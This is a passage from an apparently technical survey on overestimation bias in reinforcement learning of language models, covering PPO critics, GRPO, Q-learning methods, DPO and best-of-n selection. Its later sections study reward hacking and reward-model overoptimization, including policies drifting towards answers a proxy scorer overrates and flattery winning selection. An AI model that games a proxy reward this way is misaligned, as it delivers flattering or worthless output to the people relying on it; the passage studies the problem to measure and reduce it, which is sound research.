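| Below 1 | 1 | They can draw the policy to overrated states until new returns correct them |
| 1 | Below 1 | They can spread to estimates for earlier states, but reach the policy only as noise |
| Below 1 | Below 1 | They can draw the policy to overrated states and spread to earlier ones |

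*VAPO* (2025), a method for training models on long chains of reasoning, sets λ separately for the critic and the policy. It adopts this from an earlier method, VC-PPO, which used 1 for the critic and 0.95 for the policy. Wei and colleagues also set the critic's λ to 1. Setting it to 1 prevents overestimates from propagating through the critic's targets, but the policy can still respond to states the critic overrates.

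In the dispute over 100, suppose the other side offers 40 and a fight is worth 35 on average, but the critic's estimate after a fight starts is 50. A strongly bootstrapped update would make the agent fight more often. Training the critic on the results would bring its estimate back towards 35, and later updates would then favour settling. Developers normally discard the critic after training, so its overestimate would affect the finished agent only if training ended before reversing the habit of fighting.

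### How accurate language-model critics are

Researchers can check a critic more easily on text than in most other settings, because they can return to any point in an answer and sample many continuations from the policy. The share that succeed is an unbiased estimate of the value at that point.

Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *VinePPO*, ran this test on a 7-billion-parameter model they trained with PPO on competition mathematics. They sampled 256 continuations at each step of a solution, which gives the sampled value a standard error of at most about 0.03. The critic's estimate was within 0.05 of the sampled value for a minority of steps early in training, and for about 65% at its best. It erred in both directions, often giving high estimates to states from which the policy almost always failed and low estimates to promising ones.

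The critic was even worse at comparing possible next steps. Kazemnejad and colleagues sampled five continuations of the same partial solution and checked whether the critic gave the best one the highest estimate. For most of training, it did this only slightly more often than the 20% expected by chance.

However, the same critic looked well trained by a standard measure, since its estimates explained 70–90% of the variance in returns. The discrepancy probably arises because a critic can explain much of this variance by distinguishing easy problems from hard ones. To choose between steps, it must detect differences within a single problem, and most steps in these solutions barely changed the chance of success.

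Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TPPO*, found a similar weakness in a newer 8-billion-parameter model. They took eight answers to each of 64 training problems and sampled 128 continuations at nine points in each answer. The critic's estimate moved in the same direction as the true chance of success 50.34% of the time at the first checkpoint and 45.91% at the last. In one solution, a false claim that an equation had only one root reduced the chance of success by 0.99, while the critic's estimate rose by 0.04.

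Noise in the sampled values could explain part of this poor result, especially where the chance of success hardly changed. But in a separate test with a fixed policy, a standard critic was right only 51.19% of the time even after Wang and colleagues left out the noisiest comparisons.

TPPO changes how the critic represents a value. A standard critic estimates each state separately, whereas TPPO's critic keeps a running total of the log-odds of success and adds each new token's contribution to it. This additive update follows from Bayes' rule. If a token is twice as common in successful continuations as in failed ones, writing it doubles the odds of success, which would raise a state's value from 0.5 to 0.67.

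TPPO's critic was right 53.94% of the time with the fixed policy and the same filter. That is still weak, but models trained with TPPO did much better on mathematics. The 8-billion-parameter model averaged 45.9% with TPPO, compared with 37.5% with PPO and 38.5% with GRPO.

Wang and colleagues argue that these errors make a critic credit the wrong tokens. This is true within a single attempt, because the difference between neighbouring tokens' advantages depends on the change in the critic's estimate. But their main experiments used λ = 1, where a critic's error affects only the baseline and cancels out over many attempts. The improvement from a better critic is therefore evidence that noise slows learning, not that the critic had been biasing the policy toward overrated states.

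VinePPO helps separate the effects of bootstrapping from those of a faulty critic. It replaces the critic with the average result of nine fresh continuations from each state, and calculates a step's advantage from the estimates before and after the step. Like a strongly bootstrapped PPO update, its update relies on an estimate for the next state, but that estimate is right on average and its random error changes with each new set of continuations, so the policy can't keep moving towards the same overrated state. With VinePPO, the 7-billion-parameter model reached PPO's best accuracy in about two-thirds of the time PPO took, even though each update took up to twice as long.

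### Which way the errors lean

Maximization bias would make a critic's value estimates too high on average in the states that the updated policy visits. The main results in *VinePPO* and *TPPO* cover the size of errors, the share of accurate estimates and the direction of changes, but not whether the estimates are too high on average. The size of errors can't settle this, because large errors in both directions could cancel out.

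The nearest evidence concerns critics whose estimates are too low. Developers often initialize a critic from the reward model, and *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (2025), which introduced VC-PPO, traces a failure in long chains of reasoning to this practice. A reward model learns to score only finished answers, and it tends to score an unfinished answer lower the more of it is missing. The critic therefore starts with estimates that are too low near the beginning of an answer and rise towards the end.

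Under PPO, the model then wrote shorter and shorter answers, and its performance got worse. This may be because GAE uses the actual reward when the model ends its answer, but a bootstrapped update relies partly on the critic's estimate when the model continues. That estimate is too low for unfinished answers, so stopping looks better than continuing.

This error is a bias with a definite direction, but it is not maximization bias. It exists before the first policy update because what the reward model learned differs from what the critic has to predict. It also violates the assumption, used in the proof by Fujimoto and colleagues, that the critic is not too low on average. *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* remedies it by keeping the policy fixed at first and training the critic on complete returns until its predictions stop improving, and *VAPO* uses the same procedure.

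### Comparisons with GRPO

If a critic's errors bias the policy update, collecting more attempts per update should not help much, because averaging reduces noise but not bias. GRPO should then improve relative to PPO as batches grow, especially where PPO relies heavily on its critic.

Wei and colleagues tested this in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. They gave PPO and GRPO the same policy objective and varied the number of attempts per update. The table shows average scores, in per cent, on five mathematics benchmarks and two computer-terminal benchmarks. They did not run the terminal benchmarks with the setting that relies most on the critic.

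| Task and attempts per update | GRPO | PPO, α = 0.1 (heavy reliance on critic) | PPO, α = 0.5 | PPO, α = 1.5 (light reliance) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 4 | 40.3 | 42.4 | 43.0 | 41.5 |
| Mathematics, 1,024 | 48.3 | 46.3 | 48.1 | 47.9 |
| Mathematics, 4,096 | 48.1 | 46.9 | 48.2 | 48.1 |
| Terminal, 128 | 29.1 | – | 33.8 | 32.0 |
| Terminal, 512 | 32.9 | – | 37.5 | 38.8 |
| Terminal, 2,048 | 38.9 | – | 39.1 | 38.5 |

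In mathematics, PPO did better than GRPO with the smallest batches. At 1,024 attempts per update, GRPO overtook the PPO version that relied heavily on its critic, and it was still ahead at 4,096. It only matched the other two PPO versions. In terminal work, GRPO matched PPO at 2,048 attempts per update but did not overtake it. The terminal result is less certain because it comes from one training run for each combination of method and batch size.

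The critic still saved computation with small batches. On terminal tasks, PPO with 128 attempts per update scored about as well as GRPO with 512 and used roughly a quarter of the computation, 91 GPU-hours against 342. The PPO figure excludes about 50 GPU-hours of initial critic training, which the PPO runs shared. At 2,048 attempts per update, GRPO matched PPO with 18–29% less computation.

To explain the pattern, Wei and colleagues measured the direction of the policy updates. A method's *alignment*, *c*, is the cosine of the angle between its average update and the true gradient. It is 1 if they point the same way. The *noise scale*, ν, measures how much individual updates vary around that average. For *B* attempts per update, the expected cosine is approximately

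$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1+\nu/B}}$$

Suppose PPO has an alignment of 0.8 and a noise scale of 500, while GRPO has an alignment of 1 and a noise scale of 4,000. With 100 attempts, the formula gives 0.33 for PPO and 0.16 for GRPO, so PPO's update points closer to the true gradient. With 10,000 attempts, it gives 0.78 for PPO and 0.85 for GRPO. GRPO overtakes PPO at about 5,700 attempts, and PPO's figure cannot exceed 0.8, however many attempts are used.

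Measurements on HalfCheetah fitted this account. Wei and colleagues estimated the true gradient from about two million simulated attempts. After the first 500 updates, every version of PPO had lower alignment than GRPO, and the version that relied most on its critic lost the most alignment as training went on. PPO had the lower noise scale in 66 of 90 comparisons. Wei and colleagues did not repeat these measurements across language-model training.

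These results are good evidence that heavy bootstrapping from an imperfect critic biases policy updates, but they do not show that the critic's values were too high. Underestimating a good action can turn the update away from the true gradient just as overestimating a bad one can, and the cosine does not distinguish the two errors.

A more accurate critic also made little difference when PPO relied on it only lightly. On math problems, Wei and colleagues compared an ordinary critic with one that was given the reference solution, which the policy did not receive. At the last token of an answer, the critic with the solution explained 97% of the variance in returns, and the ordinary one explained 53%. Yet the trained models' accuracy on validation problems never differed by more than 0.9 percentage points.

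That seems to conflict with the large gains from TPPO's critic. One possible explanation is that seeing the solution mainly helps a critic judge whether an answer is correct, while TPPO improves the critic's estimates of how each step changes the chance of success. The studies also used different models and training settings, which could also account for the difference.

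## Q-learning applied to language models

Some researchers have trained language models with Q-learning or closely related methods, and maximization bias could appear in these systems in its original form. Such methods are a minority, and according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models* (2025), they are not primary components of frameworks for training on human feedback. Their main advantage is that they can learn from old attempts, including those of other agents, whereas policy gradients mostly need fresh ones. This matters when attempts are hard to collect, for example because a person has to take part.

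Q-learning methods for language models usually soften the maximum, restrict it to familiar actions, or keep it out of the training targets. These changes should reduce the bias, but the main experiments report task scores and do not compare predicted values with actual returns, so they don't show how much bias remains.

### Why a large maximum is costly and risky

If each action is a token, finding the maximum takes little compute, because a network calculates a value for every token in the vocabulary in one pass. Learning is slow, however, because a reward at the end has to propagate back through every token. *ArCHer* (Zhou, Zanette and colleagues, 2024) reports that a token-level method took more than ten days to converge on a task where imitating the best attempts took less than one day.

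If an action is a whole turn, the chain is much shorter, but the system has to write out and score every candidate turn it compares. *QLASS* (2025) contrasts the 18 possible actions in Atari games with the unlimited number of texts a language agent could write.

More options also mean more inflation. For equally good options with normal errors, it rises from 1.16 standard deviations with five options to about 4.4 with 128,000. Döring, Wille and colleagues (2025), in *ADDQ*, prove a lower bound that takes account of the amount of data. Suppose a decision leads to *k* equally good actions, the system has tried each one *N* times, and their rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ. Q-learning then overestimates the decision by at least

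$$\frac{\gamma\,\sigma\sqrt{\ln k}}{\sqrt{\pi \ln 2}\,\sqrt{N}}$$

Going from 5 actions to 128,000 multiplies this bound by only 2.7, and about seven times as many trials of each action would offset the increase. But there are 25,600 times as many actions to try, and in practice a system never tries most tokens in most states. A maximum over the vocabulary therefore compares mainly extrapolated values.

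The number of options can also bias a choice between two courses of action. In the dispute over 100, suppose the other side offers 40, and the agent could fight in any of five ways. Each way yields 85 after a win and −15 after a loss, so at even odds it is worth 35. If the agent has tried each way twice, there is about a 76% chance that at least one has won both times. Q-learning would use the highest of the five averages, which has an expected value of about 73, as the value of fighting, and would usually reject the offer. A target that averaged over the five ways would be 35 on average.

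### Sampling a few candidates

CHAI, a 2022 method for dialogue, draws several candidate turns from a fixed language model and takes the maximum Q-value among them. Zhou and colleagues used only five candidates when they compared CHAI with ArCHer, and CHAI still took about four times as long to run as ArCHer.

Sampling reduces the inflation because the maximum is taken over fewer estimates. The highest of 16 independent estimates is too high by 1.77 standard deviations on average, compared with 4.4 for the whole vocabulary. Repeated candidates reduce the inflation further, since two copies of the same command have the same estimate. The language model also tends to write plausible turns, so few candidates are strange actions with wildly wrong estimates.

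However, a sample can miss the best action, which lowers the target. In the failing-program example, the agent patches with probability 0.75, and patching is worth 0.6 and rewriting 0.2. If it samples two actions and knows their values exactly, the higher value averages 0.575 instead of 0.6, because both samples are rewrites one time in sixteen. The net error of a sampled maximum therefore depends on both the noise in the estimates and the quality of the candidates.

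### Where each method puts the maximum

Q-learning methods for language models differ in what they treat as an action. ILQL (implicit language Q-learning), introduced in *Offline RL for Natural Language Generation with Implicit Language Q Learning* (Snell, Kostrikov and colleagues, 2022), treats each token as an action, as does ShiQ (Clavier, Grinsztajn and colleagues, 2025). ArCHer treats a whole turn as an action. Digi-Q (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) trains agents that operate a phone, and its actions are single commands, such as a click at a given position.

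| Method | Action | Maximum in the training target | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| ILQL | Token | Softened, over actions in the data | Lower of two critics, penalty on tokens absent from the data, policy kept near the data |
| CHAI | Turn | Yes, over sampled turns | Candidates from a fixed model, penalty on high values when trained offline |
| ArCHer, online | Turn | No, average over the policy's turns | Lower of two critics, fresh attempts |
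| ArCHer, offline | Turn | Softened | Lower of two critics, policy kept near the data |
| Digi-Q | Device command | No, average over the policy's commands | Candidates from a model that imitates the data |
| ShiQ | Token | No estimate from later states | Observed rewards, penalty for leaving the original model |

ILQL learns from a fixed dataset of reward-labeled text. It replaces the maximum with an *expectile*, a lopsided average. ILQL fits the state value V to the action values Q by minimizing squared errors, weighted by τ where Q lies above V and by 1 − τ elsewhere. At τ = 0.5, V is the ordinary average. As τ approaches 1, V approaches the highest value among the actions in the data.

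Suppose two actions are equally common in the data and both have a true value of 0.5, but their estimates are 0.6 and 0.4. A hard maximum gives 0.6 and an expectile with τ = 0.9 gives 0.58, so most of the overestimation remains. An expectile therefore protects only weakly against noise in the estimates of actions that appear in the data. Its main benefit is that it leaves out actions that never occur there.

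As a further safeguard, ILQL computes its targets from the lower of two estimates, though both come from the same transformer, so their errors are probably correlated. To generate text, ILQL starts from a model that imitates the data and raises the probability of tokens with high estimated advantages. The imitating model gives some probability even to very unlikely tokens, whose estimated values may be badly wrong, so Snell and colleagues also added a penalty from conservative Q-learning that lowers the values of tokens that do not appear in the data.

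ArCHer's online version does not take a maximum when computing its targets. It samples turns from the current policy, averages their estimated values, and uses a policy gradient to move the policy towards turns to which its critic assigns high values. This can still cause overestimation, in the same way as in other systems that train a policy against a critic, so ArCHer uses the lower of two critics' estimates.

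Digi-Q separates learning values from choosing actions. It trains a critic on stored attempts, with targets that average over the policy's actions. It then samples 16 commands in each state and trains the policy to imitate the one with the highest estimated value, provided that its estimated advantage is large enough. The highest estimate tends to be inflated, so the policy may learn to imitate a command only because its value was overestimated. But the inflated estimate is never used as a target for an earlier decision, so the error does not propagate.

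Other recent methods change what the model learns to predict. *Q-SFT* (2024) turns token-level Q-learning into a form of supervised fine-tuning, so the model needs no new, untrained value outputs. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) applies token-level action values to online training from human feedback. The critic in *Natural Language Actor-Critic* (2025) describes in words what is likely to happen after an action, and learns from its own description of the next step. This critic could pass on an overoptimistic description, but it does not take a numerical maximum.

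### What the comparisons show

Taking a maximum during training has benefits as well as risks. Snell and colleagues compared ILQL with single-step methods, which estimate how well the behaviour in the data performs and maximize only when they generate text. In the test, an agent asks questions about a hidden picture and loses a point for each turn in which its dialogue does not identify the picture. ILQL and the single-step method scored about the same, at −5.21 and −5.14. When questions that drew a yes or no answer also lost points, ILQL did better, scoring −5.57 against −5.91, and −6.57 against −7.63 under a stricter version of the penalty.

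The stored dialogues contained many such questions, so an agent had to depart from the data to do well. A target that leans towards the best next action allows this, whereas one that averages over past behaviour is calculated as if the agent will keep acting as in the data. Any inflation in ILQL's estimates was too small to cancel the benefit of leaning towards the best action.

Zhou and colleagues ran the most informative test of a safeguard, training small GPT-2 models on a fixed set of Twenty Questions games. In each game, the agent loses a point for every turn until it guesses a hidden word. A score of −20 means it never guesses the word.

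| Critic's target | How the policy is trained | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Expectile | Imitates the data, with more weight on high-advantage turns | −14.1 |
| Value of the next turn in the data | The same | −14.5 |
| Expectile | Policy gradient plus imitation | −15.3 |
| Expectile | Policy gradient alone | −20 |
| No critic | Imitates the best tenth of attempts | −15.4 |

Replacing the expectile with a target that contains no maximum changed the score by only 0.4. Training collapsed when the policy was no longer kept close to the data. Zhou and colleagues attribute the collapse to turns outside the data, whose values the critic cannot estimate reliably. If they are right, the main risk in offline training is that the policy learns to choose actions the critic overrates, and a careful training target alone cannot prevent that.

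In Digi-Q, the model that collected the data succeeded on 25.0% of shopping tasks. With the same critic, imitating the best of 16 commands raised the success rate to 58.0%, and a policy gradient raised it to 37.5%. Weighted imitation, the best option in Twenty Questions, lowered it to 19.4%. The policy gradient moved the policy more than twice as far from the data as the best-of-16 method did. Staying close to the data therefore helps only if the method can still move towards better actions.

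Success also rose steadily as Bai and colleagues increased the number of candidates from 1 to 16. If the critic's errors had dominated its rankings, adding candidates would eventually have made the policy worse. Up to 16, the benefit of having more candidates to choose from outweighed the harm from choosing ones the critic had overestimated.

Digi-Q also scored 58.0% with a bootstrapped critic and 37.5% with one trained on complete returns. Bai and colleagues attribute the difference to noise in the complete returns. On this task, avoiding bootstrapping would have hurt performance more than removing any bias helped.

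None of these comparisons measures overestimation. ArCHer's main ablations all keep the second critic, so they do not show what it contributes. Bai and colleagues did check their critic against human judgements of 483 states, but they first shifted its estimated advantages so that they averaged zero, which would hide any uniform overestimate.

Outright failures of Q-learning are also hard to interpret. Zhou and colleagues could not get a token-level version of DQN to score above zero on their tasks. In *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025), Q-learning fell to near-zero accuracy when the only reward came at the end, but worked well with rewards for intermediate steps. Maximization bias could contribute to such failures, but the second result suggests that sparse rewards alone can cause them.

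### A soft maximum is also inflated

Developers often penalize a language model for moving away from the model they started with, called the *reference policy*. The penalty is the KL divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ, multiplied by a coefficient β. With this penalty, the best policy no longer puts all its probability on one action, and Clavier and colleagues show that the maximum in the Q-learning target becomes a *soft maximum*:

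$$q(s,a) = r + \gamma\,\beta \ln \sum_{a'} \pi_{\text{ref}}(a' \mid s')\, e^{\,q(s',a')/\beta}$$

As β falls towards 0, the soft maximum approaches the ordinary one. As β grows, it approaches the average under the reference policy.

Noise inflates a soft maximum too, because the exponential gives more weight to errors that are too high. Suppose *n* actions are equally good and equally likely under the reference policy, and their estimates have independent errors $e_i$ with standard deviation σ. If the errors are small compared with β, the error in the soft maximum is approximately

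$$\bar e + \frac{1}{2\beta}\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i e_i^2 - \bar e^{\,2}\right)$$

where $\bar e$ is the average error. On average $\bar e$ is 0 and the bracket is σ²(1 − 1/*n*), so the inflation is about

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}\left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)$$

With four actions, σ = 0.1 and β = 1, the inflation is 0.004, compared with 0.103 for a hard maximum. This reduction shrinks as β gets smaller. A soft maximum over four equally likely actions is at most β ln 4 below the hard maximum, so with β = 0.01 the inflation is at least 0.089.

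If the actions are not equally likely, the factor 1 − 1/*n* becomes 1 − Σπ(*a*)², where π is the best policy under the penalty. A language model often puts nearly all of its probability on one next token. If one token has a probability of 97% and another has 3%, the factor is only about 0.06, however large the vocabulary. With σ = 0.1 and β = 1, the inflation is about 0.0003 per token.

Small errors can still add up over a long answer when γ is 1. If each of 1,000 tokens added an error of 0.0003, the first estimate would be too high by 0.3, which is large when the reward is at most 1. With four equally likely tokens at every step, the overestimate would be almost 4.

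Large errors are also dangerous. Suppose β is 0.05 and the reference policy gives a useless token a probability of 0.0001. If the token's value is overestimated by 0.46 and all the other values are correct and equal, the new policy will choose that token about half the time. The penalty therefore protects well against small errors but much less against the large ones that extrapolation can produce.

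The usual remedies require extra networks. Clavier and colleagues note that a system with two critics can require up to five networks, which is impractical if each has billions of parameters. ShiQ learns how far the model's outputs should shift from those of the reference policy, without using a second critic or an older copy of the network. Its training target uses the observed rewards for the rest of the attempt, minus the penalty, rather than an estimate for the next state.

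They made this last change to speed up learning. With a one-step target, a final reward affects the first token only after as many updates as there are tokens. The change also keeps an inflated estimate for a later state out of the target. On a test of multi-turn function calling, ShiQ outperformed two methods that do not use Q-learning. However, all the experiments used stored data, so new attempts could not correct the value of an overrated token.

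### The argument from equivalence

One could argue more generally that every language-model agent trained by policy gradients must overestimate, because policy gradients with an entropy or KL term are equivalent to soft Q-learning, a language model can be read as a Q-function, and Q-learning overestimates.

The first premise comes from Schulman, Chen and Abbeel (2017), in *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning*. To see what it covers, write the action value as a state value plus a term for the policy:

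$$Q(s,a) = V(s) + \beta \ln\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)}$$

Soft Q-learning reduces the squared difference between this value and a target *y*. If the actions come from the current policy, the average update is proportional to

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\left(y - \beta\ln\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}} - V\right)\left(\beta\,\nabla\ln\pi + \nabla V\right)\right]$$

The part with ∇ ln π is a policy gradient that subtracts the penalty from the return and uses V as the baseline. The part with ∇V trains a critic.

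The same target *y* appears in both parts, but the equivalence does not specify how *y* is computed. In ordinary soft Q-learning, *y* contains the soft maximum of the estimates for the next state, so noise in those estimates inflates it. A policy gradient that used this target would have the same bias. GRPO uses the observed return, so it corresponds to a version of soft Q-learning that also learns from complete returns and has no later estimates in its target. The equivalence therefore implies the bias only for policy gradients that already bootstrap from inflated values.

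Schulman and colleagues demonstrated the match in practice by building a Q-learning method that learned much like A3C, a policy-gradient method with a bootstrapping critic. *A short variational proof of equivalence between policy gradients and soft Q* (2017) describes a looser match, in which policy gradients and soft Q-learning give the same result "in expectation, and trained to optimality", so this match does not cover errors during learning.

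The second premise comes from Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024). In *From r to Q*, they prove that when each token is just appended to the text, reward functions and Q-functions correspond one to one, with each reward function matched to its optimal Q-function. A token's reward is its action value minus the value of the next state.

Any language model can be interpreted as a soft Q-function, even one that has never received a reward. *Direct Value Optimization* (2025) states that a language model is an optimal soft Q-function "under some reward". That reward is derived from the model's own Q-values, so the Q-values are exactly right for it. They can be too high only relative to a different reward, such as the one the developer intended, and the proof does not connect the two rewards.

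A model's probabilities also do not show whether its values are too high overall, because adding 10 to every output for the next token would raise every action value but leave the probabilities unchanged. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (2018) similarly notes that training by policy gradient alone cannot determine a constant added to all the action values in a state. An agent trained this way can prefer the wrong action, but its policy does not contain an estimate of how much reward it will get.

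### Preference training

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers without a separate reward model. For each pair, it raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the other, measured against the reference policy. DPO can also be read as Q-learning that fits action values to the preferences.

Adding up the relation between action values and rewards over a whole answer, with γ = 1, gives

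$$R(\text{answer}) = V(\text{prompt}) + \beta\ln\frac{\pi(\text{answer})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{answer})}$$

The values of all the intermediate states cancel, and so does the value of the prompt, because it is the same for both answers. DPO therefore learns from a difference between two complete answers, and an inflated estimate of a later state cannot propagate to an earlier token.

DPO can still make other kinds of errors. In a small test by Clavier and colleagues, with three options worth 2.5, 2 and 1, it converged to the wrong probabilities because the simulated judge always preferred the better option, while DPO assumes that judges sometimes choose the worse one.

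Errors can also persist in DPO with a fixed set of pairs, because the model may come to favour answers that nobody has compared. The problem is worse in offline Q-learning because, as *VLM Q-Learning* (2025) points out, the algorithm repeatedly maximizes estimates without new experience to correct them.

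## Best-of-n selection and loops that keep the best candidate

Even if a training method contains no maximum, a developer can bring back the winner's curse by choosing the agent's highest-scoring answer. If the developer samples 16 repairs of a failing program and keeps the one that a scorer rates highest, that repair's score will tend to be too high.

### How much the winner's score is inflated

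Suppose the candidates' true quality is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation *s*, and the scorer adds an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation *e*. The scores then have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{s^2+e^2}$. The highest of *n* scores averages $\kappa_n\sqrt{s^2+e^2}$, where $\kappa_n$ is the expected highest of *n* independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The value of $\kappa_n$ is 1.03 for four candidates and 1.77 for 16.

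A high score reflects both quality and error. On average, quality accounts for a share $s^2/(s^2+e^2)$ of any score, and error accounts for the rest, so

$$\underbrace{\kappa_n\sqrt{s^2+e^2}}_{\text{winner's score}} \;=\; \underbrace{\frac{\kappa_n s^2}{\sqrt{s^2+e^2}}}_{\text{true quality}} \;+\; \underbrace{\frac{\kappa_n e^2}{\sqrt{s^2+e^2}}}_{\text{inflation}}$$

The table shows the averages for *s* = 1.

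| Scorer error *e* | Candidates | Winner's score | True quality | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16 | 1.97 | 1.58 | 0.39 |
| 1 | 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| 2 | 16 | 3.95 | 0.79 | 3.16 |

A random candidate has a true value of 0 on average, so selection helped in every row. With *e* = 1, the best of 16 candidates has an average score of 2.50 and an average true value of 1.25. As long as the errors are normally distributed and equally large for all candidates, adding candidates keeps improving the winner, and the candidate with the highest score is the best choice. Multiplying every score by $s^2/(s^2+e^2)$ corrects the overestimate without changing the ranking.

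The forecast matters when the agent compares the winner with an option outside the group. In the dispute over 100, suppose an agent drafts 16 plans for fighting. Their chances of success average 50%, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and the scorer's errors have the same standard deviation. On average, the winning plan scores 75% but has a true chance of 62.5%. A fight is therefore worth 62.5 − 15 = 47.5, not the 60 calculated from the score. An agent that trusts the score will reject an offer of 50 that it should accept. It can make this mistake even if training gave it no tendency to overrate its prospects.

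### When choosing the highest score does harm

Selection can make the result worse if the scorer is less reliable for some candidates than for others. Suppose 90% of an agent's repairs are careful patches worth 1, and the scorer rates them exactly. The other 10% are sweeping rewrites worth 0, and their scores have normally distributed errors with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. About 16% of the rewrites then score above 1, higher than any patch.

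| Candidates | Chance that the winner is a patch |
|---|---|
| 1 | 90% |
| 2 | 96% |
| 4 | 94% |
| 16 | 77% |
| 100 | 20% |

A second candidate helps because a patch usually scores higher than a rewrite. With more candidates, it becomes likely that at least one rewrite's score is overestimated by enough for it to be selected.

Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, describe four ways true quality can change as the number of candidates grows: it can rise steadily, fall steadily, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. They state that any bounded measure of quality has at most one turning point as candidates are added. That holds if quality rises with the score up to some level and falls beyond it, but there can be several turning points if the relationship between score and quality is more irregular.

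Rare, very large scoring errors can cancel the benefit of selection, even when the errors are unrelated to quality. Suppose an error gives one candidate in 1,000 an extra 100 points. A group of 16 contains such a candidate 1.6% of the time, and a group of 1,000 contains one 63% of the time. That candidate wins whatever its quality, so on average it is no better than a random candidate.

Picking the highest-scoring answer can be worse than picking one at random if the largest overestimates go to bad answers, as happens with reward hacking. If the top 5% of scores all belong to worthless flattery, the highest-scoring of 16 answers is worthless 56% of the time, compared with 5% for a random answer.

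### Over-optimizing a reward model

The best-known measurements of this problem come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a "gold-standard" reward model in place of human judges to label the data for training other reward models, the proxies. They then optimized language models against the proxies, using either best-of-n or a policy gradient, and compared the proxy scores with the gold scores. The gap between the two is the amount by which the actual reward falls short of the predicted reward. With enough optimization, the gold score peaked and then fell.

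The relationship between proxy and gold scores was similar for both methods. A policy gradient can therefore produce inflated scores even though its update contains no maximum. This probably happens because a fixed reward model makes the same error each time the policy repeats an answer, so the policy keeps moving towards answers that the reward model overrates.

Larger language models gained less from this optimization but had a similar gap between proxy and gold scores. Penalizing movement away from the original model allowed a higher proxy score at a given distance but did not measurably improve the gold score. Khalaf and colleagues cite a 2024 result that such a penalty can also fail when the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning very large errors are relatively common.

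The same pattern appears in methods such as DPO that train no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) measured how often GPT-4 preferred a model's answers to those in the dataset, and fitted a formula from the earlier work:

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

Here *d* is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, and α and β are constants fitted to the data. Under the formula, quality peaks when ln *d* = α/β − 1 and returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times that value of *d*. The formula fit the data with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence.

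### Limits on best-of-n and more cautious selection

The scorer's worst-case average error on winning answers grows with the number of candidates, *n*. Best-of-*n* can make any particular answer at most *n* times as likely as a single draw would, so the scorer's mean squared error on winners is at most *n* times its mean squared error on single draws. If the root-mean-square error on single draws is ε, the average error on winners is at most ε√*n*. For ε = 0.05, this limit is 0.2 with 16 candidates and 1 with 400, which is the whole range if rewards lie between 0 and 1.

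Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, combine this risk with the benefit of a larger sample. Leaving out constants and logarithms, they prove that best-of-n falls short of a good comparison policy by at most about

$$\frac{C}{n} + \varepsilon\sqrt{n}$$

*C* measures how rare the comparison policy's answers are in the original model's output. A larger sample shrinks the first term because it is more likely to contain a good answer, and increases the second because it is also more likely to contain a badly overrated one. Huang and colleagues construct cases in which the loss grows about as fast as the second term. From 16 to 100 candidates, that term grows 2.5-fold, while the inflation with normally distributed errors grows only 1.4-fold.

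Huang and colleagues propose a more cautious method, InferenceTimePessimism. It calculates a threshold score from a sample of answers and never deliberately selects an answer below it. The probability of accepting an answer above the threshold rises in proportion to the margin. A separate setting controls how strongly the method favours high scores, so drawing more candidates does not make it greedier. They prove that its loss shrinks in proportion to ε, the best rate any method can guarantee in their framework. In some cases, the loss from best-of-n shrinks no faster than ε to the power of 2/3, even with the ideal number of candidates.

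They compared the two methods on school mathematics problems, using a small language model and 8,192 candidates per problem. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy relative to the original model.

| Size of reward model | Best-of-n | InferenceTimePessimism |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion parameters | −5.6 | +0.9 |
| 2 billion | +4.1 | +5.6 |
| 3 billion | +12.1 | +12.0 |
| 7 billion | +13.1 | +12.4 |

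Best-of-n did harm only with the weakest reward model. With the two largest reward models, it worked about as well as the cautious method did at its best setting. Many of the differences across the full set of tasks were not statistically significant. The choice of reward model mattered much more than the choice of selection rule.

Khalaf and colleagues tested another cautious method, *soft best-of-n*, which picks a candidate at random but makes higher-scoring candidates more likely to be picked. They took 60,000 answers to one prompt and made the proxy score match the true score except in the top 5%, where a higher proxy score meant lower quality. With about 50 or more candidates, soft best-of-n with a well-chosen setting got about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n. In a separate experiment with trained reward models, some proxies always disagreed with the true reward, and the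 best policy was then not to select. Their procedure for finding the right setting needs a sample of true scores, so it still depends on a trustworthy measure of quality.

### Learned scorers and exact tests

A second learned scorer may not reveal the first one's mistakes. Bastani and colleagues showed, for other kinds of predictive model, that a model can be accurate and well calibrated on ordinary data and still overrate the options that an optimizer picks. They also surveyed 55 papers in *Management Science* that reported gains from data-driven decisions, and all but two estimated those gains with a predictive model.

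A test that accepts all correct answers and no wrong ones has no error, so choosing a candidate that passes causes no inflation. If the agent in the failing-program example succeeds in half of its attempts, at least one of four attempts succeeds 94% of the time, and an exact test will identify it.

Real tests can miss faults. Suppose a proportion *p* of repairs are correct and pass, and a proportion *f* of the wrong ones also pass. If the developer keeps one of the passing repairs at random, it is correct with probability

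$$\frac{p}{p + (1-p)f}$$

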